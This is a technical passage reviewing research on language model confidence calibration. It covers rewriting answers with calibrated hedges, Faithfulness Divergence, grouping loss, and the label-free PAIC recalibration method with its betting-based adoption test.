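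Token probability and agreement do not require a model to rate its own answer, so a bias towards its own answers cannot directly affect those scores. The bias could affect linguistic confidence, because the three raters are among the five models tested and so sometimes rate their own answers.

To build the lexicon, Yeh and colleagues collected hedges ranging from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt". For each one, GPT-OSS-20B wrote 20 sentences that nobody could check, based on templates such as "The neighbour is home." The three rating models scored every sentence three times, giving up to 180 scores per hedge. The researchers then fitted a Beta distribution to each hedge's scores.

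### Faithfulness Divergence

Yeh and colleagues also introduce Faithfulness Divergence, which measures how much the truth would surprise readers who had believed the hedge. It treats the distribution S as a belief and updates it with the correctness label y:

$$S = \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta) \qquad S^* = \text{Beta}(\alpha + y,\; \beta + 1 - y)$$

$$\text{FD} = (\alpha + \beta)\,\text{KL}(S^* \,\|\, S)$$

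The KL term measures how far the belief moves. Multiplying it by the concentration increases the penalty for a mistake when readers agree about how confident the answer sounded. For example, a wrong answer with a mean confidence of 0.8 has a divergence of 1.90 if the concentration is 20 and 1.25 if it is 2. By contrast, the Brier score averaged over the distribution increases as the distribution gets wider.

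At high concentrations, the divergence is roughly half the odds that the hedge gave against what happened. With a mean of μ, that is μ/(2(1 − μ)) for a wrong answer and (1 − μ)/(2μ) for a right one. If the hedges are perfectly calibrated, a share μ of these answers is right, and the average is

$$\mu \cdot \frac{1-\mu}{2\mu} + (1-\mu) \cdot \frac{\mu}{2(1-\mu)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Calibrated hedges therefore average about 0.5, however well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Underconfidence can lower this average. If answers are right 80% of the time, a hedge that means 80% averages 0.5, while one that means 67% averages 0.4. A hedge that means 50% scores just under 0.5 on every answer, right or wrong. Yeh and colleagues say that the measure is not a proper scoring rule and should be used alongside calibration error.

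### Comparing the recalibration maps

The researchers fitted four kinds of map on the first 30% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. The table shows averages ± standard deviations over the 15 combinations of model and dataset, before any rewriting. "ECE" is the generalized version, which spreads each answer over several bins according to its distribution, and "FD" is Faithfulness Divergence.

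| Map | Linguistic confidence, ECE | FD | Token probability, ECE | FD | Agreement, ECE | FD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.280 | 1.487 ± 0.628 | 0.262 | 68.9 ± 96.5 | 0.267 | 2.112 ± 0.762 |
| Platt scaling | 0.109 | 0.486 ± 0.042 | 0.085 | 0.500 ± 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.506 ± 0.051 |
| Histogram binning | 0.110 | 0.488 ± 0.042 | 0.090 | 0.514 ± 0.104 | 0.060 | 0.502 ± 0.047 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.114 | 0.685 ± 0.530 | 0.090 | 1.646 ± 1.495 | 0.065 | 0.718 ± 0.439 |
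| Temperature scaling | 0.127 | 0.547 ± 0.148 | 0.102 | 0.646 ± 0.380 | 0.080 | 0.520 ± 0.056 |

Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression have almost the same ECE. For linguistic confidence they differ by at most 0.005, while each map's results vary by about 0.02 between combinations. A flexible map probably helps so little here because plain answers all sound about equally confident, with average scores between 0.78 and 0.84 on the three datasets. The map mainly has to replace one number with the model's accuracy. Temperature scaling is slightly worse, perhaps because it cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it, and average accuracy on TruthfulQA was 49%.

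The maps differ more clearly in divergence. Platt scaling and histogram binning lower it to about 0.5, the value for perfect calibration. Isotonic regression leaves it at 0.685, with a standard deviation of 0.530, so the method must have done much worse in some combinations than in others. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to instability on small calibration sets. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so a 30% calibration set contains about 245.

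The paper does not say what form the instability takes. Judging from the formulas, one possible cause is that isotonic regression can produce certainties of exactly 0 or 1. A mean of 1 makes β zero, and the method presumably replaces it with one millionth, as it does for other zeros. A wrong answer with that score and a concentration of 20 would then have a divergence of about 264. One such mistake in about 1,300 answers would be enough to explain the gap of 0.2 between isotonic regression and Platt scaling.

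This would also explain why the ECE hardly differs, since moving a few answers from 95% to 100% changes the average gap very little. Uncorrected token probabilities show the same pattern, with an ordinary ECE and a very large divergence. If false certainty is the cause, Laplace smoothing or Venn–Abers prediction should remove most of the difference in divergence, but the comparison included neither method.

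### What the hedge says about one answer

Even with good calibration, linguistic confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC before correction was 0.538 on MMLU, 0.497 on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.616 on TruthfulQA. On SQuAD 2.0, where the models were right 56% of the time, a well-fitted map would give nearly every answer a hedge that means about 56%, so readers could not tell which answers to check. Token probability and agreement did better, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.65 on all three datasets.

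The next table shows results for the text itself, after Platt scaling and rewriting. The three rating models scored how confident each finished answer sounded. The figures are again averages over the 15 combinations.

| Version of the answer | Generalized ECE | Faithfulness Divergence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.297 | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| Written with an instruction to hedge | 0.279 | 1.47 | 0.57 |
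| Rewritten, using linguistic confidence | 0.177 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Rewritten, using token probability | 0.160 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Rewritten, using agreement | 0.146 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Agreement was the best input on all three measures. It needs repeated sampling, which Yeh and colleagues list as its main drawback.

The rewriting undid some of the improvement. With agreement as the input, ECE was 0.060 for the corrected scores but 0.146 for the finished text. Yeh and colleagues call the transfer into language "near-lossless" because intended and perceived confidence correlated above 0.9, but a correlation can be high even if every hedge sounds 10 points too confident.

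Part of the loss may instead come from the generalized ECE, which can penalize a hedge for being vague. On TruthfulQA, the agreement-based hedges had a divergence of 0.47 and an ECE of 0.20. The model that always said "maybe" in the earlier example would have similar figures, so we can't tell from these figures whether the hedges were wrong or just vague.

Rewriting could also make the divergence worse. For GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU, the divergence rose from 0.579 to 1.118 with linguistic confidence and to 1.333 with token probability, although ECE fell slightly in both cases. With agreement, it stayed about the same, at 0.563.

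All these figures depend on models' judgments of how hedges sound. The same three models rated the phrases for the lexicon and then the rewritten answers, so RALC may be choosing hedges that suit its own graders. Yeh and colleagues checked the models' ratings against human ratings of hedged sentences collected by Tao and colleagues and found a rank correlation of 0.85, but the rating prompt included examples from the same source.

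### Asking the model to hedge

Telling the model to hedge when uncertain takes much less compute, but it changed generalized ECE by no more than 0.033 in 14 of the 15 combinations tested. The exception was Gemma-4-31B on MMLU, where generalized ECE fell from 0.284 to 0.146.

The format may explain part of that improvement. On MMLU, the plain prompt asked for only the option letter, while the hedging prompt asked for a sentence. The raters gave the plain answers an average confidence of 0.78. If Gemma, the largest of the five models, was right more than 78% of the time, a full sentence could have improved its calibration by making it sound more confident. RALC reduced the ECE further, to 0.080 with agreement.

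Tao and colleagues got better results from a similar instruction on SimpleQA. ECE fell and AUROC rose for all eleven models they tested, though barely for GPT-5. For gpt-oss-20b, which RALC also used, ECE fell from 0.727 to 0.542, whereas Yeh and colleagues found a drop of only 0.017 on TruthfulQA. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, and it may be easier for a model to detect a gap in its knowledge than a common misconception it has learned. The two studies also scored hedges differently, so the question set may not explain the whole difference.

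Prompting could have limited effect because models do not use different phrases for clearly different levels of confidence. In Liu and Cohan's tests, the average internal confidence behind each phrase varied little within a dataset, with a standard deviation of 8% to 29% of the mean, depending on the model.

A model can be trained to add the hedge itself. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question and gave each answer a hedge that matched its agreement with the others. They then trained three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on the hedged answers, so that the models would later need to generate only one response per question. Their measure of how well hedges match agreement is 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 when the two are unrelated.

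| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt to hedge | Trained, hedge woven in | Trained, hedge added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Hedges added after the answer, such as "It is likely.", worked less well than hedges that were part of the answer sentence. This is a little surprising, because a model that has already written its answer could use it when choosing the hedge. In the published examples, a hedge within the sentence comes before the answer, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director". Eikema and colleagues suggest that models learn hedges within the sentence more easily because the wording is more natural.

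*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps. Reinforcement learning first teaches a model to give numeric confidence scores that match how often its answers agree with each other, and a second model then turns those scores into hedges. On a refined version of the same measure, the rewriting lowered a trained Llama 3.1 8B's result from 0.84 to 0.82 and left Qwen3-8B's at 0.83. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers only prompted to hedge, scored 0.61 to 0.70. However, matching a model's agreement is easier than matching its accuracy, because a model can be consistently wrong.

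### Using a map from another dataset

Yeh and colleagues also fitted Platt scaling on one dataset, with agreement as the input, and applied it to the others. The table shows how much this reduced the generalized ECE of the rewritten answers.

| Map fitted on | Used on MMLU | Used on SQuAD 2.0 | Used on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

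Every imported map helped on average, as did those for the other two inputs. Moving a map between SQuAD 2.0, TruthfulQA and MMLU is easier than moving one from GSMHard to GSM8K, because the models were overconfident on all three. Average agreement exceeded accuracy by 33 points on both SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, and by 18 points on MMLU. A map from MMLU therefore lowers confidence on the other two datasets, but not by enough.

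MMLU's own map probably works best on MMLU, although the TruthfulQA map appears to do better. Yeh and colleagues explain such cases by the target dataset's weaker overconfidence, which gives its own map less to learn from. But their percentages and absolute figures imply starting errors on MMLU of about 0.21 for its own map, 0.18 for the SQuAD map and 0.33 for the TruthfulQA map. These should have matched, because the plain answers should have been the same in each test. The final errors work out at about 0.10 with MMLU's own map and between 0.12 and 0.13 with either of the others.

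The starting errors on TruthfulQA are consistent, and the map fitted on SQuAD performed better there than the map fitted on TruthfulQA itself. With token probability as the input, the SQuAD map reduced the error by 61% and the TruthfulQA map reduced it by 42%.

### How people respond to placed hedges

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (September 2026) tested how hedges affect people's decisions. They used recordings of a puzzle that a person and an AI model solve together. The person, called the Helper, sees a target pattern of four blocks. The model, called the Worker, sees 24 similar-looking pieces but not the target. The Helper describes a piece, such as a pink spiral, and the Worker chooses one, places it and reports what it did. If two pieces fit the description, the Worker may pick the wrong one without either partner noticing.

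The researchers showed recorded turns to 210 people, who took the Helper's point of view. For each turn, they rated how likely the Worker was to have chosen the right piece, then decided whether to accept the move or intervene. The Worker was right on only about 36% of the turns. Each participant saw one of five versions:

- the Worker's original message
- the message plus an exact description of the chosen piece
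- the message and description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves and on no right ones
- the message and description, with hedges wherever the model's own uncertainty was above a threshold
- the original message plus a view of the board

With the original message alone, people accepted 78% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Descriptions lowered acceptance of wrong moves to 57%, and perfectly placed hedges lowered it further to 36%, close to the 30% for people who could see the board.

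The next table separates the moves with hedges from those without. It compares acceptance of the same moves with a description alone and with hedges added.

| Move | Perfectly placed hedges: before | After | Hedges from the model's uncertainty: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 59% | 34% | 57% | 41% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 51% | 37% | 56% | 62% |
| Right, hedged | none | none | 87% | 49% |
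| Right, not hedged | 79% | 74% | 69% | 72% |

When hedges were placed on exactly the incorrect moves, people accepted 34% of those moves, down from 59%. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty also made people more cautious, but mostly in the wrong places. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% for correct moves with a hedge and rose from 56% to 62% for incorrect moves without one.

People may have taken the lack of a hedge as a sign that the move was right. But the rise is small and could be due to chance. None of the differences between these hedges and descriptions alone was statistically significant. With perfectly placed hedges, acceptance of unhedged errors fell instead, from 51% to 37%.

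The model's hedges failed mainly because its uncertainty poorly predicted its mistakes. The hedges marked 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong, only slightly more than the 64% expected from marking moves at random. To measure uncertainty, the researchers had asked GPT-4.1 in a separate prompt for a probability for each piece. These probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.65 over 554 placements, but on the turns used in the study the AUROC was 0.5, which is chance level.

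Recalibration would not have solved this problem. GPT-4.1's token probabilities implied 97% confidence on average, but only 53% of the placements were right. Temperature scaling cut their ECE from 0.44 to 0.16, but AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.62.

Poelitz and colleagues compared answers with and without hedges, and their participants judged recordings instead of working with the model. RALC's graded hedges could work differently, since a reader might treat "almost certainly" and "possibly" as different degrees of warning, but nobody has tested them on people. When agreement was the input to the rewriting, the hedges' AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.66, so many wrong answers would still sound more confident than right ones.

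## What recalibration cannot correct, and repair without new labels

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80% of them right, but every mistake comes from confusing minutes with hours. The scores are perfectly calibrated, yet someone who knew about the confusion could predict every mistake. Dey and colleagues use this example to show that a confidence score can fail either by having the wrong value or by lacking information that would separate right answers from wrong ones.

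If the model had reported 0.9 instead, its average squared loss (the Brier score) would have been

$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.9)^2 + 0.2 \times (0 - 0.9)^2 = 0.17$$

Lowering every score to 0.8 reduces the loss to 0.16. No other single score gives a lower loss, so a recalibration map can remove only 0.01 of the loss. A predictor that identified the confused answers could remove the remaining 0.16.

### Three parts of the squared loss

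Let P be the raw score, and let Z be everything a predictor could use about a question and its answer, such as the topic, the answer's length, the model's internal activations and P itself. Among answers with the same Z, a share m(Z) is right. Among answers with the same raw score, a share q(P) is right. If a map τ changes P to τ(P), the error on one answer is

$$Y - \tau(P) = [Y - m(Z)] + [m(Z) - q(P)] + [q(P) - \tau(P)]$$

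The first bracket averages zero among answers with the same Z, and the second averages zero among answers with the same P. When we square the sum and take the average, the products of different brackets therefore vanish:

$$E[(Y - \tau(P))^2] = \underbrace{E[(Y - m(Z))^2]}_{N} + \underbrace{E[(m(Z) - q(P))^2]}_{I} + \underbrace{E[(q(P) - \tau(P))^2]}_{\text{mapping error}}$$

N is outcome noise, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows Z. I is the grouping loss, which comes from giving the same score to answers with different chances of being right. Only the mapping error depends on τ, so it is the only part that recalibration can reduce. In the example, N is 0, I is 0.16 and the mapping error falls from 0.01 to 0. The refinement part of the Brier score, described earlier, is the sum of N and I.

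The differences between topics described earlier are one source of grouping loss. Nobody can observe m(Z) directly, so *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) estimates a lower bound on the total grouping loss. The method takes cases with similar scores, divides them into regions with similar internal activations, and measures how much accuracy varies between regions, after subtracting variation expected by chance. For BART, an older text model, the paper found grouping loss on topics missing from the fine-tuning data but not on familiar ones, and isotonic regression did not remove this loss.

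Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found the same problem in language models. They asked Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured confidence by agreement among samples. The scores looked well calibrated overall but were far off for almost all of the Indian and Chinese people. The estimated grouping loss for birth dates was only 0.002, compared with a Brier score of 0.114, but this estimate is a lower bound and an average over everyone, so errors could still be large for a small group. Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, found substantial grouping loss when language models answer questions, though less in larger models.

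### The cost of keeping the order

Isotonic regression can add a further loss, because its map may never decrease. Suppose three equally common answers have raw scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a grader gives them 0, 1 and 0.5 points. The score identifies each answer exactly, so N and I are both zero, and a map that swapped the last two scores would have no loss. A never-decreasing map cannot swap them. The best it can do is 0, 0.75 and 0.75, with a loss of

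$$G = \frac{0^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.25^2}{3} = \frac{1}{24} \approx 0.04$$

Dey and colleagues prove that the best never-decreasing map has a total loss of N + I + G and that its scores are perfectly calibrated. A calibration check on those scores would therefore not detect I or G.

An experiment in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) suggests that the order of confidence scores can matter more than their values when the questions change. The researchers trained reasoning models to state a confidence score, with targets based on either the model's observed accuracy or a probe of its internal activations. Keeping the order from observed accuracy but using the probe's values cut ECE from 0.096 to 0.047 on familiar kinds of questions, but hardly changed it on unfamiliar ones (0.228 to 0.233). Using the probe's order with the observed-accuracy values lowered ECE on unfamiliar questions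 to 0.145.

### Fitting the map to a probe's predictions

The mapping error is correctable in principle, but an ordinary map needs graded answers to the questions on which it will be used. As the transfer tests with mathematical questions showed, a map fitted on one dataset can make calibration worse on another. Probe-Anchored Isotonic Calibration (PAIC), the method that Dey and colleagues propose, replaces the missing labels with predictions:

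1. Train a probe on graded source questions. The probe predicts whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations and token probabilities.
2. Collect answers to the new target questions, without grading them, and record each answer's raw score and the probe's prediction.
3. Fit isotonic regression to these pairs, with the probe's predictions in place of correctness labels.
4. Apply the resulting map to the raw scores of later answers. The probe is no longer necessary.

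For example, if the probe's predictions average 0.6 for answers with a raw score of 0.9, the map turns 0.9 into 0.6, unless it has to merge that score with neighbouring scores.

A user who can run the probe on every answer would usually do better to use its predictions directly. PAIC is for systems where this is impossible or impractical. For example, a company's interface may reveal token probabilities but not activations, or other software may require a single score whose ranking of answers has already been tested.

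Other methods without correctness labels use different substitutes. Zollo and colleagues use agreement between two answers, but this did not always work on new questions. Their map from token probability to agreement, when fitted on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another, gave worse results than the raw token probabilities. A version that first learned to predict agreement transferred better. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses a second model as a reference, but that model must already be approximately calibrated.

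### Which probe errors matter

PAIC does not need an accurate probe. In the example with minutes and hours, a probe that predicts 0.8 for every answer misses the confusion completely, but it leads to the best possible map. At each raw score, what matters is the probe's average error:

$$b(p) = E[g(Z) - Y \mid P = p]$$

Here g(Z) is the probe's prediction. Errors in opposite directions cancel if the answers have the same raw score. If ‖b‖ is the root-mean-square of b(p) and u is the extra loss from fitting the map on a limited number of questions, Dey and colleagues prove that

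$$\text{loss of PAIC} - (N + I + G) \le \bigl(\lVert b \rVert + \sqrt{u}\bigr)^2$$

More unlabelled questions reduce u but leave b unchanged.

A simulation of three probes with the same average squared error shows how much the difference matters. Two were 8 points too high for one group of answers and 8 points too low for another group with the same raw score. The third was 8 points too high for every answer. With 2,000 calibration questions, the first two led to maps within 0.00004 of the lowest possible loss. The third led to a map with an excess loss of 0.0064, 16 times that of the uncorrected scores.

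With real probes, too, the most accurate one may not produce the best map. In one test on GSM8K, a probe made of shallow decision trees had a lower loss than a linear probe (0.091 against 0.094) but produced a worse map (0.090 against 0.088).

Without target labels, nobody can tell whether the errors cancel. Suppose the probe predicts 50% for answers with a certain raw score. Their true accuracy could be 40% or 60%, and the unlabelled data would be the same in either case. Any corrected score is at least 10 points off in one of the two cases, which gives an excess loss of at least 0.01. This limit applies to every method that uses only the raw scores and the probe's predictions.

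Probes can fail badly on new data. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a probe that uses a video model's activations to predict whether the model has seen enough to answer. Its ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, the probe's accuracy was 14% with the old cutoff and 87% with a cutoff chosen on the new data. The repair the researchers tested needed labels.

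### Results on changed questions

Dey and colleagues tested PAIC on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, two small open models from 2024. Each model answered every question eight times, and the raw score was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The researchers tested three shifts from source to target questions: from easier to harder MATH problems, from GSM8K to MATH, and from history and general knowledge to science. They used 500 graded source questions and 500 ungraded target questions. For the history and science questions, an automated grader graded each answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

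The table shows squared loss on new target questions for five of the six combinations. The GSM8K to MATH rows repeat earlier figures and add PAIC and the probe. PAIC used a probe made of decision trees. The target labels column gives the loss for isotonic regression fitted on 250 graded target questions.

| Change of questions | Model | No correction | Isotonic, source labels | PAIC | Isotonic, target labels | Probe used directly |
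|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to harder MATH | Qwen | 0.229 | 0.210 | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.139 |
| GSM8K to MATH | Llama | 0.247 | 0.238 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.200 |
| GSM8K to MATH | Qwen | 0.176 | 0.185 | 0.165 | 0.160 | 0.148 |
| History to science | Llama | 0.325 | 0.099 | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| History to science | Qwen | 0.253 | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.074 |

In all six combinations, PAIC had a lower average loss than every map fitted to source labels. Its loss was 4.9% to 16.4% lower than that of isotonic regression on those labels. It was close to the loss of the map fitted on target labels, but using the probe directly gave a lower loss than PAIC every time. The gap was largest for Qwen on harder MATH problems, where the probe's loss was 0.139 and PAIC's was 0.196.

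Most of the benefit seems to come from fitting on target questions. Isotonic regression fitted to the same probe's predictions on source questions did worse than PAIC in all 18 comparisons (three for each combination). The flexibility of isotonic regression mattered much less. Beta calibration, a parametric method, did almost as well as PAIC when fitted to the same predictions on the same target questions by minimizing squared error. PAIC's average advantage was between 0.0001 and 0.0014.

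The choice of probe can also determine whether PAIC does better or worse than no correction. When Llama was calibrated on GSM8K and tested on MATH, PAIC with a linear probe had a loss of 0.235 after training on 500 source questions. With 1,000, the loss rose to 0.249, slightly worse than no correction. With the tree probe, the loss was 0.218 in both cases.

### Where the repair failed

PAIC helped less when the raw score was already better. In a second study, the researchers applied a scorer trained on GSM8K answers to harder MATH problems. Refitting the map on 777 ungraded target problems lowered Llama's loss from 0.238 to 0.232 overall but raised it by 0.005 on prealgebra. For Qwen, refitting made no clear difference, and isotonic regression on source labels remained slightly better.

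Another test changed only how a problem was presented. The models tracked red tokens as they moved between crates, and the researchers renamed the crates, reordered the facts or added irrelevant details. They kept each model's original answer and measured the model's confidence in it again after each change. The old labels remained correct, so the researchers could reuse them. PAIC still improved on the raw scores, but isotonic regression fitted to those labels and the changed presentations did better. Its loss was 0.246 for Llama and 0.241 for Qwen, compared with 0.251 and 0.247 for PAIC.

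A broader comparison tested Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 at 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B on yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and science questions from ARC. PAIC had no clear advantage over the best map fitted to source labels in any of the eight combinations of model and dataset. For all four models on BoolQ, reducing a richer predictor to a map of the raw score raised the loss by 0.012 to 0.017. Qwen 2.5 32B showed the same loss on BoolQ but a small gain on ARC, so the effect depends on the questions as well as the model.

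### Betting on a new map

PAIC can fail without any visible sign in unlabelled data, so users have to check it on graded target questions before using it. Comparing the new scores with the probe cannot replace this check, because the probe matches itself perfectly even when it is wrong. Dey and colleagues use a test based on betting, an approach that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed for estimating averages in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020).

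For each graded question j, let D_j be the new map's loss minus the old score's loss, averaged over the answers to that question. Let B be the largest size that this difference could have. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets a fixed fraction s of the money that the new map will do better. After n questions, the gambler has

$$W = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \left(1 - s\,\frac{D_j}{B}\right)$$

If the new map is no better on average, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected final amount is at most one dollar. Because the amount can't be negative, Markov's inequality limits the chance of ending with at least 20 dollars to 1 in 20. Adopting the new map only if W reaches 20 therefore leaves at most a 5% chance of adopting a map that does not reduce the loss. With ten candidate maps, the threshold rises to 200.

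Suppose the new map improves every question by a tenth of B and the gambler bets half the money each time. The money grows by 5% per question and passes 20 dollars after 62 questions. Real improvements vary, so the test usually takes longer. Nobody knows the best fraction in advance, so the researchers average the results from five fractions between 0.05 and 0.9.

The guarantee requires a random sample of target questions that nobody used to fit the maps. The user must also choose the candidates, the test and the number of questions beforehand.

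The alternative was to use an empirical Bernstein bound and adopt a map only if its average improvement exceeds a safety margin. Part of this margin depends on B, however small the observed differences are. For a map that moves no score by more than 0.2, B is 0.36. With 250 questions and one candidate, that part alone is about 0.025. PAIC's improvement for Qwen on the change from GSM8K to MATH was only 0.010, so it could not have passed this test.

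The researchers compared the two tests on 47,400 allocations of their saved answers. The betting test adopted a candidate with lower loss on held-out questions in 42.95% of them, compared with 15.09% for the Bernstein bound. With 250 graded questions, the figures were 67% and 17%. Neither test adopted a candidate with higher loss on the held-out questions.

Of the candidates that betting adopted, 99.3% were richer predictors that need more than the raw score. Betting chose a PAIC map only 125 times out of 20,356. At least one PAIC map passed the test in 33% of allocations, but a richer predictor usually had a lower loss.

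The need for this test also limits how much grading PAIC saves. In the table above, isotonic regression on 250 graded target questions did about as well as PAIC. Someone who can grade only 250 questions could use them to fit a map or to test one, but would need separate questions to do both.

### Looking for leftover patterns

A map can pass the betting test and still leave predictable errors. To look for them, Dey and colleagues subtract each corrected score from the correctness label and check whether similar answers have similar leftover errors. In the opening example, the leftover error is 0.2 for a right answer and −0.8 for a wrong one. These errors average zero across all answers, but not across the answers that confuse minutes with hours.

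The audit compares pairs of answers. If r and r′ are their leftover errors and k measures how similar the answers are, it estimates

$$E[\,r\, r'\, k(Z, Z')\,]$$

Suppose the function k, called a kernel, is 1 when two answers are of the same kind (both confused or both not) and 0 otherwise. Two right answers contribute 0.2 × 0.2, and they make up 64% of pairs. Two wrong answers contribute 0.8 × 0.8, and they make up 4%. The average is 0.0256 + 0.0256, or about 0.05, so the audit detects a pattern. If k uses only the confidence score, every pair counts as similar, so the mixed pairs cancel the others and the average is zero.

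Answers to the same question often share a mistake, which could look like a pattern across questions, so the audit compares only answers to different questions. To estimate how large the result could be by chance, the researchers centre each question's contribution and multiply it by a random number with mean zero. They repeat this about 2,000 times and report a pattern if the real result is larger than 95% of the random ones.

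The audit needs labels, and it can find only patterns that its features reveal. In simulations where one group was 5 points more accurate than its score and another was 5 points less accurate, the audit detected the problem 13% of the time with 100 questions, 44% with 500 and 98% with 2,000. A small audit that finds no problem is therefore weak evidence that there is none. A test based on the score alone reported a pattern only about 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

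On real answers, the audit used a linear probe and found leftover patterns in all 30 sets of PAIC scores. A related audit, which uses decision trees to find groups with large leftover errors, identified one such pattern in 510 of Qwen's answers to MATH problems. Their average raw confidence was 0.92, but only 1.2% were right. The researchers traced this pattern to the limit of 1,024 tokens after inspecting 20 long answers, all of which had hit the limit before reaching a final answer. Flagging every answer with exactly 1,024 tokens finds almost the same group without activations or probes.

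### Deciding which answers to review

Lowering squared loss does not necessarily improve decisions about which answers a person should check. Suppose the penalty is 1 for accepting a wrong answer and c for each review, and reviewers never make mistakes. The best rule for a calibrated score is to accept an answer if its confidence is at least 1 − c.

With c = 0.15, the cutoff is 0.85. In the opening example, the system uses the raw score of 0.9 and accepts everything, at an average cost of 0.20. With the corrected score of 0.8, it sends everything to review, which lowers the cost to 0.15. Reviewing only the answers that confuse minutes with hours would cost 0.03, but the score doesn't distinguish them from the others. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the cost of imperfect decisions into one part due to miscalibration and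 another due to grouping loss.

Small changes in scores near a cutoff can greatly change the share of answers accepted. For Qwen on harder MATH problems, refitting PAIC on target questions lowered the highest corrected score from 0.900015 to 0.899516. With a review cost of 0.10, the share of answers accepted fell from 73% to zero, although the squared loss hardly changed.

A strictly increasing map leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so a user could get the same decisions by moving the cutoff on the raw score. With enough labels, choosing that cutoff directly may work better than recalibrating first. Dey and colleagues compared the two approaches on scores from a trained scorer that had already been recalibrated. With the same labels, PAIC led to higher average costs than choosing the cutoff directly in 23 of 24 settings. The averages came from overlapping splits of the same data,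 so the 24 results are not independent.

In another test, Qwen checked its own MATH answers in a second pass, using P(True). The researchers calibrated these checks on source labels, then used them both directly and as the probe for PAIC. At a review cost of 0.10, PAIC accepted only 6 of 598 answers, and its average cost was 0.104, compared with 0.115 for the direct checks and 0.100 for reviewing everything. At a review cost of 0.25, the direct checks had an average cost of 0.191, compared with 0.245 for PAIC and 0.250 for reviewing everything. The second pass took 0.04 seconds per answer, while writing the answer and computing its original confidence took 11.2 seconds, so replacing the checks with a map would have saved little time.
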